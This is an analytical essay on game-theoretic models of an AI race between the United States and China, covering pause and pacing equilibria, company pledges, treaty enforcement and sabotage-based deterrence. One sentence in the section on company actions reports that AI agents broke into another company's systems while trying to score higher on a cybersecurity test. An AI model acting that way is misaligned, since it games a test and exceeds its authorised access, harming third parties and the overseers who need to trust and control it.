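| | Either country, no gap | Leader, gap of 0.2 | Laggard, gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if both make the same choice | 50% | 88% | 12% |
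| Cost needed to answer a pause with a pause | 1.6 | None | 3.6 |
| Cost needed to answer a race with a pause | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

With no gap, a cost below about 1.6 puts the countries in Preemption, where only a race is stable. A cost between 1.6 and 8.9 puts them in Trust, the stag hunt, and a cost above 8.9 puts them in Safe Harmony.

With a gap of 0.2 and a cost of 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races, the outcome called Subversion. The leader would probably win anyway, so it has little reason to risk a catastrophe for extra speed. The laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause and a 38 percent chance if it races alone, so it will accept considerable danger to race.

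A pause is easier to sustain when winning the race brings a smaller advantage or depends more on luck. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, evenly matched countries can sustain a pause once the cost exceeds 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 has almost the same effect, because a country that cuts corners is then less sure of winning. The effect of a riskier race is harder to interpret, because the same 15 percent represents both the danger of racing and the speed it brings. If both rise to 30 percent, a mutual pause becomes stable at a cost of only 0.6, but a country would pause alone only if the cost reached about 21.

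A pause in this model is also much milder than a halt to frontier training, and closer to careful development. When both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so safely. A country that pauses alone still has an 18 percent chance of winning if it is level with its rival, and a 62 percent chance if it leads by a gap of 0.2.

The model gives different results if a country that pauses alone is sure to lose, as it nearly would be in a full halt. Level countries can then sustain a mutual pause once the cost exceeds 2.3, up from 1.6. On the same scale, this is exactly the condition in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. But a country would never pause while its rival raced, however large the cost, because it would face the same 15 percent risk either way. The danger therefore doesn't affect its decision, as in Tan's model. Safe Harmony and Subversion both disappear.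 A mutual race is always stable, though a mutual pause can be stable too.

### Whether a close race helps

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 strengthened the case for cooperation, although many Americans concluded from it that the United States had to race harder. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot dead. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent with all ten miles to go, may as well run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race. Goldstein and Salib think that when two countries are level in AI, each one's fear of losing should likewise outweigh its hope of winning.

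They also consider the objection that a growing lead might bring ever larger rewards, for example if AI speeds up its own development. The leader would then have good reason to keep racing. But when two countries are level, each gains little from extra effort because its rival can match it. Chinese models still trail American ones by several months, so this point applies less well to the United States today than it would if the country had lost its lead.

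Roussel and colleagues seem to reach the opposite result. They say that the temptation to sprint is greatest when countries are neck and neck, and that Preemption dominates near parity. Their formulas give a more complicated picture. With *w* = 1 and σ = 0.1 again, the stable outcomes are:

| Cost of catastrophe | No gap | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mutual race | Mutual race | Mutual race |
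| 2 | Mutual pause; mutual race | Mutual race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Mutual pause; mutual race | Mutual pause | Mutual pause |
| 10 | Mutual pause | Mutual pause | Mutual pause |

At a cost of 2, a gap between the countries makes a mutual pause unstable, because the laggard will not keep to it. At a cost of 5, a gap helps, because the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, so the laggard need not fear a race and pauses too. With exact parity, a mutual pause can be stable at a lower cost than with a gap, but a race also remains possible at a higher cost.

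At a cost of 5, a gap helps only if the leader can pause alone and still probably win. If a pause means a complete halt, the leader can't do that, and a gap only makes agreement harder. A laggard with a gap of 0.2 would then keep to a mutual pause only if the cost exceeded 4.9, compared with 2.3 for level countries. This version of the model supports Goldstein and Salib and suggests that China, as the laggard, would be harder to satisfy than the United States.

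Whether an agreement serves a state's interest also depends heavily on whether it preserves the leader's advantage. Cancelling the race would leave neither country ahead, so the one closer to winning would give up a great deal. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint American-Chinese laboratory that would give both countries the best systems at the same time, which would also end the United States' lead. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a mutual pause preserves the lead. A pause with a restart date might therefore suit Washington better than a joint project, while Beijing would prefer the joint project.

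Equally capable countries may have the best reason to sign an agreement, but may still worry about cheating. Gan finds that an agreement between such countries holds only if a country advancing in secret would need a substantial lead to gain a decisive advantage. If a lead of a few weeks were enough, either country could win by resuming training while the other was still observing the pause.

An experiment gives some support to the idea that laggards take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people playing in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced the company one step, or unsafe development, which advanced it one and a half steps and paid more. Every unsafe choice increased the chance that a winner would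 suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race.

Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead, but the opponent's behaviour mattered more. In a level race, a player who had just chosen safe development had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe development if the opponent had just done so. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference.

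The finding about laggards is tentative. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned to test it, and it was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. In the experiment, the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, and each round paid more if both players were unsafe than if both were safe. The experiment therefore shows how people react to a rival who cuts corners, but did not test whether a shared danger would deter them from doing the same.

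### Repeated choices and risks that add up

The models by Roussel and colleagues and by RAND's Abraham, Kavner and Moon let each country choose only once. In a real pause, governments would have many chances to reconsider, and they might learn to trust each other. Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), finds that repeated choices can instead make things worse.

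Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the only equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds the prospect of "wonder weapons" from an AI breakthrough, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the contest fiercer and less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

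This result is a problem for Katzke and Futerman, who count the threat of war among the reasons for restraint. A country that fears a preemptive strike may stop its project, but it may also hide the project, defend it or strike first. The risk of losing control of AI is a better basis for agreement because a country cannot protect itself from that risk by getting ahead in AI development.

The risk of a race accumulates, even though each step may look acceptable on its own. Suppose every new generation of AI carries a 3 percent chance of catastrophe. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 26 percent. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a government that weighed the whole prize against only the next generation's risk would race, but it would prefer a mutual pause if it counted the risk from all ten.

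But the timing of the risk could also weaken a pause. Roussel and colleagues expect that a country would want to pause only until a head start would benefit it more than further safety work. Two governments that agreed on the danger at the outset could disagree about when they had reached that point, and the one more eager to restart might not wait for the other.

### When the two governments see different dangers

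Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of catastrophe as a known number that is the same for both countries. Suppose instead that one of two evenly matched countries puts the cost at 5 and the other at 1. The first would join a mutual pause, but the second would race anyway. The first would then race too, since it would pause alone only if it put the cost above 8.9. One complacent government can therefore prevent a pause, so persuading Washington of the danger achieves little unless Beijing is also persuaded and each government knows that the other is.

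*The Selfish Moratorium* concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the risk. It argues only that a pause can be in a selfish state's interest, and that governments are becoming more worried. Domestic politics could also hinder a pause. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces an election every four years, and may prefer a quick success to a policy that serves the country in the long run.

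More competitors would make restraint harder. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed and makes the winning system more likely to cause a catastrophe. With enough companies, all of them race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. The model is about companies, but states face a similar problem. A government that is 90 percent confident that each of five rivals will hold back, and judges them independently, is only 59 percent confident that all five will.

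Even if both governments see the danger and no third country interferes, they could still race because each expects the other to. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they think American companies and officials have exaggerated the threat. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

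## The view that rivals can hold back without a treaty

Countries that compete for years can punish each other without a treaty. If one broke a mutual pause, the other could start racing too and refuse to pause again. Each might therefore hold back for fear of setting off a permanent race, even if racing would benefit it more in any single year.

Suppose the United States and China collected the payoffs in Gan's table every year, and each paused until the other broke the pause, then raced in every later year. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. If the United States broke the pause, it would get 3.2 instead of 2.5 in the first year, a gain of 0.7. China would then race as well, so the United States would get 1.0 instead of 2.5 in every later year, a loss of 1.5 a year. If the contest has a probability δ of continuing from one year to the next, the expected loss is 1.5 × δ/(1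 − δ), which exceeds the gain once δ is greater than 32 percent.

But a breakthrough in AI could end the contest, and the winner would then have no reason to fear later punishment.

### A contest that ends when AGI arrives

Abraham and colleagues allow for this in a repeated version of their RAND model. In each round, both countries choose between the baseline pace and the faster, riskier one. If AGI arrives, the game ends with the same payoffs as in the one-round version. If it doesn't, both countries collect interim returns from the AI they have built so far and choose again. The interim return is *C* for each country if both hold back, *D* if both accelerate, and *F* for a country that accelerates alone.

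If the chance that AGI arrives in any round is *h*, the grim trigger keeps both countries at the baseline pace when:

*c* + (*C* − *D*)(1 − *h*)/*h* > *h*(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + (*F* − *D*)(1 − *h*)

The left side is what a country loses by setting off a permanent race. It bears the shared cost, *c*, when AGI arrives, and until then it gets the interim returns of a race instead of the returns of restraint. The right side is what the country gains by moving first, in the one round before its rival responds.

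The table below uses the earlier values for a near-complete halt, with *A* = 10, *B* = 4, *x* = 0 and *c* = 2. With these values, racing is the best choice in a single round whatever the rival does. The illustrative interim returns are 1 if both hold back, 0.5 if both race and 1.5 for racing alone.

| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Loss from setting off a race | Gain from moving first | Can restraint hold? |
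|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 80% | 2.1 | 2.6 | No |

Abraham and colleagues find that when advanced AI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, countries can hold back as long as slower work gives them higher returns than a mutual race, because they expect to live with those interim returns for a long time. Restraint fails once the chance of arrival exceeds about 64 percent a round.

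A full halt might not meet that condition, because both countries could keep using their existing systems but would give up the income from better ones. If the returns in the example are 0.5 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race, the threat is too weak whatever the chance of arrival. The model therefore supports pacing, which lets both sides keep earning from new systems, more clearly than a pause.

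Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of AGI arriving fixed, which they list as a limitation. That chance would probably rise as AI systems improved, so the threat of a race would weaken just as cheating became most dangerous. Restraint could also fail long before then. If both countries know in which round the threat will stop working, they know that a race will begin in that round anyway. The threat then deters neither country from cheating one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Restraint is more likely to last if neither country can tell which round is the last safe one, so confident forecasts that AGI is about to arrive could undermine it.

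### Two firms and a safety threshold

In the RAND model, the danger depends only on whether anyone accelerates. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), it depends on how far AI is ahead of safety work. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to build capability, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or in society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could happen at any time, and the danger grows or stays the same as the distance increases. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firms pause, a system already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety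 work catches up.

A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. Racing adds 1 − *g* to the speed at which capability grows, compared with keeping to the threshold. Two cutoffs follow from this:

- If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the danger is below this rate, both would rather race together than pace together, and only racing is an equilibrium.
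- A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. If the danger is above this rate, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never will. Racing everywhere is then no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.

Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. (Because the danger of a race changes over time, Fudenberg and Koh compare the cutoffs with an "effective hazard", the constant level of danger that would make racing equally attractive.)

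In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. One firm is on the threshold and slightly ahead of the other. If it slows down to the threshold's speed, its rival will catch up. The leader's payoff, in units of its initial profits, is 0.370 if both firms then keep to the threshold and 0.340 if they then race. Racing from the start would give it 0.345. The leader should therefore slow down only if it expects its rival to also keep to the threshold once it catches up, much as in a stag hunt.

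Neither firm needs a treaty in this model because each sees the other's progress and can respond immediately. A firm that breaks away therefore starts a race instead of gaining a lead. In Gan's table, each side would then be choosing between 2.5 from a mutual pause and 1.0 from a mutual race, because it could not get the 3.2 from advancing alone. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, below the upper cutoff, a grim trigger can sustain pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing together to racing together.

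Pacing is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, the firms are more patient, or safety work advances faster. Patience matters if the danger of a race grows over time, because patient firms give more weight to the later, worse years. Faster safety work reduces what a firm can gain by outrunning it. In the example, suppose the danger is a constant 0.4 above the threshold. If safety advances at half the top speed, only racing is stable. At three quarters, both racing and pacing are stable, and at nine tenths, only pacing is stable.

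However, safety research cannot always end the race. If the danger is zero at the threshold and grows in proportion to the distance above it, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety work advances almost as fast as AI, because the two firms rise above the threshold slowly and may face little danger for a long time. A late start also makes restraint harder. If both firms are already far above the threshold, they would have to forgo growth and live with the danger for a long time while safety caught up, and beyond a certain distance they prefer to race.

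### When the best systems are hidden

AI companies often use a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Profits and danger begin only at deployment, which is also when the rival learns of the advance. During the lag, a firm can race in secret and build a lead. Its rival will race once it finds out, but cannot catch up.

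The table shows how long the lag can be before pacing breaks down. The values come from the example, the danger is constant above the threshold, and the discount rate comes from Fudenberg and Koh's example. The unit of time is arbitrary.

| Danger above the threshold | Equilibria if progress is visible at once | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing | Pacing never holds |
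| 0.6 | Racing; pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | Racing; pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | Pacing | Any lag |

Pacing works only with a very short lag when the danger is 0.6, but the lag can be about seven times as long when the danger is 0.9. With any lag, two evenly matched firms can also get stuck racing each other, however great the danger, because neither can make the world safer by slowing down alone.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest doing this through outside evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, who would work inside the firm and report on its unreleased systems.

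The paper models firms and notes only in a footnote that its results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. States might find restraint easier in some ways. A disaster costs the firms only their profits, while a government would also consider its citizens' lives. Governments also care more than firms about their relative position, which moves β closer to α. As β approaches α, neither side gains much from progress that both make, and the lower cutoff falls towards zero. Pacing could then hold even if the danger were slight, but the upper cutoff would not change, and a race would remain possible.

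But in the model, a lead brings higher profits and never a decisive victory, so a firm that discovers cheating can always retaliate by racing. A government that fears Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which a lead of months could disarm a nuclear power, cannot count on being able to retaliate. The results therefore apply better to the years before such a lead is possible than to the period when it is within reach.

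### Pausing from behind

A country that is losing the race might do best to stop, even if the leader has promised nothing. If it has almost no chance of winning, it mainly influences how dangerous the leader's victory will be. Visibly stopping puts less pressure on the leader to hurry and gives it more time for safety work. The leader might then slow down too, since it expects to win anyway and would rather win safely. The model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman supports part of this reasoning, because its leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

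Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if a laggard races and 10 percent if it stops. If it races and there is no catastrophe, it has a 10 percent chance of winning. The laggard values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's at 0 and a catastrophe at −2. Its expected value is then −0.32 if it races and −0.20 if it stops, so it should stop. But if it considers its rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe, its expected value is −1.76 if it races and −2 if it stops. It should then race, because racing gives it its only chance of a better outcome than catastrophe.

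The laggard must also gain little from having the second-best system, and must trust the leader to use the extra time for safety. The leader must be able to see that the laggard has stopped, and to restart in time if the laggard resumes. If there are several laggards, they all have to stop.

The formal models, however, describe cases where only the leader holds back. In the outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while its rival catches up. The laggard's progress creates no danger in that model, because only the most advanced system can cause a disaster. If the laggard slowed down, the leader would have less reason to wait.

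Pausing from behind can work only if the laggard is close enough to make the leader hurry but too far behind to have much hope of winning. China probably has too good a chance of winning. Its models are only months behind, and in the example from Roussel and colleagues, even a clear laggard could triple its chance of winning by racing alone. A country much further behind has less to lose by stopping, but its decision would hardly affect the leader's pace.

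### What companies have promised

AI companies have faced a similar choice for several years, without a treaty and mostly without laws that limit their speed. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading developers carried on. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced an AI company, xAI, that July.

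Amodei (2026) argues in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later models. If other companies agreed, they had little reason to stop even if their rivals did. The letter's failure is therefore weak evidence about what companies would do when they considered the danger serious.

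In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it, according to *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* by Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords. Hunt saw no sign that companies could or would arrange this themselves. In June, Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown or pause. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic said the leading laboratories would all have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. According to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic would not stop alone because it would fall behind without making the world much safer.

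The employees who asked Washington in July for the tools to slow down described the same problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Their statement, which 1,386 people have signed, says every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Amodei called for pacing in a September essay, and Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon supported the call.

If these statements are sincere, the companies are in a stag hunt and mainly need assurance that the others will hold back too. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also call for everyone to slow down, since it would gain from its rivals' restraint whether or not it held back itself. Such statements are therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than actions that put the company at a disadvantage. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted by Scientific American, doubted that Anthropic's call in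 June was genuine and thought that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

### What companies have done alone

Some companies have slowed down for short periods. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had to pause model training after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic announced temporary changes to its pace around the start of September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than one-off decisions.

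Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Anthropic committed to taking only one of them by itself, which was to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Fudenberg and Koh recommend this kind of transparency, and it is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down. The other steps were coordination among companies in democratic countries and then coordination with governments such as China's. Amodei noted that some useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, so even restraint among American companies might need government help.

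On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.) In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

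Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although the forecasters think this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company does not lose six weeks of progress. The estimate covers only timing, and Anthropic's next model may also be safer and harder to steal if the company uses the six weeks well.

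Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Lifland estimates that such a wait, if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped to gain "even an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not achieve this.

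The mathematician Olle Häggström criticises the new offer more harshly. He had earlier compared the race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) likens the offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

Anthropic does not seem to have lost its investors' support through restraint on this scale. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a long halt, during which the company could lose its competitive position.

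Amodei also hopes to influence rivals through what he calls a "Race to the Top". In his second essay, he says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies usually become more interested in it. This could spread safety practices without an agreement, but Amodei admits that it works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic thereby encourages others to race to superintelligence as well.

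### The search for a common limit

Companies can match one another's restraint only if they agree on what counts as going too fast. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can see the safety threshold, but real companies have no such threshold. On November 23, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with safeguards required before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

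In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose pacing and say that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They published it on the same day as Amodei's essay. Their rule would apply to everyone, whereas Anthropic had announced a delay of its own.

However, models also improve through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that need not make them better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became far more capable. Its rivals would then struggle to tell whether it was holding back, as they would if they could not see its internal systems.

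These companies all operate under American law, and none has yet given up a large lead, so their conduct is weak evidence of what rival states would do. Lifland's plan for the United States to pause first and then negotiate would be a bolder test. The pause would partly be meant to show China that Washington was serious. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. The size of the American lead limits how long Washington could wait for China's response.

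## The view that a pause needs penalties, payments and force

Some writers think countries will keep to a pause only if someone punishes those that break it or rewards those that comply. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say in *Superintelligence Strategy* that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged", because armed forces want many of the capabilities a pause would forbid. Supporters of this view disagree about who should apply the pressure and whether it would work on a country as powerful as the United States or China.

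### How large a penalty or payment must be

In Gan's table, a country whose rival pauses gains 0.7 by advancing instead of pausing, so a penalty above 0.7 would make pausing the better choice. The effect on the whole game depends on whether the penalty also applies when both countries advance.

| Penalty | Advance alone | Mutual pause | Mutual race | Pause alone | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
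| None | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 on any advance | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Chicken |
| 0.8 on any advance | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Harmony |
| 0.8 on advancing alone | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Stag hunt |

With a penalty of 0.5, a country would pause if its rival raced, but would still advance if its rival paused. A penalty of 0.8 on any advance would make pausing the best choice in every case. But if the United States and China both raced, hardly anyone could impose it on them. The last row is more realistic because the country that kept the pause punishes the one that broke it.

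The penalty must be larger if a country might escape it. It has to exceed 1.4 if the country expects to escape punishment half the time, and 3.5 if it expects to escape four times in five. The second figure is more than the payoff from advancing alone.

A reward of more than 0.7 for pausing would also change a country's choice. But someone would have to keep paying the reward for as long as the pause lasted, whereas a threat that works never has to be carried out. The two countries also can't solve the problem simply by having one pay the other. If the United States paid China 0.8 while both paused, China would get 3.3 and would no longer want to advance. But the United States would be left with 1.7, so its own gain from breaking the pause would rise from 0.7 to 1.5.

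### The limits in the 2025 draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies mostly on penalties. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require monitoring of those above 10²², and limit further training of existing models to 10²³ operations. The last limit is meant to prevent large improvements to the 50 to 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025.

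Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Countries would have 120 days to find and declare these clusters. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the level at which monitoring begins and two years to reach the banned level, so a small hidden cluster would have little use. Monitored training runs would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. The draft also forbids research that would make AI more capable or cheating harder to detect, including work on more efficient AI chips.

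An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body would do the daily work under a Director-General, who could change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

### Disputes and the ladder of responses

A country that suspected a violation would notify the accused country, the Director-General and the Council. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation was not good enough, the accuser could ask the Council for a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware,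 call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions".

These actions include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, members would first try restrictions on trade and assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A country that used force would have to state its targets and its conditions for stopping, and could not use force to take territory or change a government. Other members would agree not to treat the action as aggression. A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still be targeted afterwards.

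The Council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China, where enforcement matters most, could each block inspections of their own territory or findings against themselves. The draft partly gets around this by letting any member with credible evidence use force without waiting for the Council, which would review the action later. The final penalty between the two countries therefore depends on what each is able and willing to do to the other.

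Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for force. The Stuxnet cyberweapon, reportedly an American and Israeli project, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In 1998, a bombing campaign followed Iraq's failure to cooperate with weapons inspectors. None of these targets had nuclear weapons. The Iranian case suggests that sabotage may only delay a weapons program, since the bombing came 15 years after Stuxnet. Sanctions did not stop North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

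*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that leaders who understood the danger would not want to race, and that other powers could deter leaders who did not understand it. Even a leader who believed that AI had a 95 percent chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone might hesitate to defy a coalition that included the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. This is plausible for a small country. But if the leader of the United States or China came to hold the same belief, the coalition would lose one of its two strongest members and have to coerce it.

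### Who pays for the punishment

Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. Suppose that China breaks the pause and the United States can either race too, for a payoff of 1.0, or keep pausing and impose sanctions that reduce its own payoff by 0.3. The United States ends up with 2.2 if the sanctions bring China back into the pause and 0.3 if they fail. Sanctions are the better choice only if they have more than a 37 percent chance of working. If several countries are in the coalition, each would also prefer that the others impose the sanctions.

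Companies may also undermine the penalty. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes how American governments spent a decade trying to pull American firms out of China with tariffs and export controls, but most firms rerouted their business instead of leaving.

Trade in AI hardware may be easier to cut off than ordinary trade. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. This would hurt a country that needed new chips, but a country that already had enough for its project could continue unless someone disabled the chips it had.

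### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that the threat of sabotage could restrain the great powers even without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" that helps to deter nuclear war. If one country came close to a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would have reason to disable its project, because they would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it. If every country knew this, none would expect to complete a bid for dominance.

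The sabotage could become more severe in stages. A country might start by spying on developers' messages and devices, then covertly tamper with training data or make chips fail more often. Next it could openly attack cooling systems and power plants with cyberweapons. The last steps would be missile strikes on data centres and then wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a country could not easily protect itself by building data centres underground. Construction would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees would still be a danger.

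Under MAIM, a country acts before its rival's project is finished, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so the comparison with nuclear deterrence can mislead. MAIM therefore offers an answer to Hunter Ash's argument that nobody could punish a country after it had built a superintelligence, but only if rivals can see the project and disable it in time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, treats this as a key assumption.

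Hendrycks and Khoja respond to an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter a determined country, because the country would lose its AI programme if it gave in and would at worst lose it if it refused.

Gan's payoffs show when this objection succeeds. Suppose a country breaks a mutual pause and has an 80 percent chance of suffering sabotage that merely returns it to the pause. Its expected payoff is 0.2 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 2.5, or 2.64, which is still more than the 2.5 from keeping the pause. Sabotage deters the country only if it leaves the country worse off than keeping the pause would. That loss would have to be about 0.18 if the chance of sabotage is 80 percent, and 0.7 if it is 50 percent.

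A failed attempt would probably be expensive. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and that a country expecting sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. They add that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop the project, because the threat could deter a country from using the riskiest methods. That may be true, but deterring the riskiest methods would not preserve a pause.

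### Whether a nuclear power can be coerced

A threat deters only if the country making it would carry it out. Suppose that sabotage would certainly restore the pause but might start a war that left the saboteur with a payoff of 0, while joining the race instead would give it 1.0. Sabotage is then better if the chance of war is below 60 percent. If the country thought a race was safer and worth 2.0, the limit would fall to 20 percent. The threat is therefore most believable from a government that is very afraid of a race, and such a government would also be the least tempted to break a pause itself.

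Governments may not be that afraid. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, counts MAIM as an example of hype about military AI. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to take the danger seriously, arguing that intelligence agencies and military cyber units already routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks, and that many American security analysts understand the stakes.

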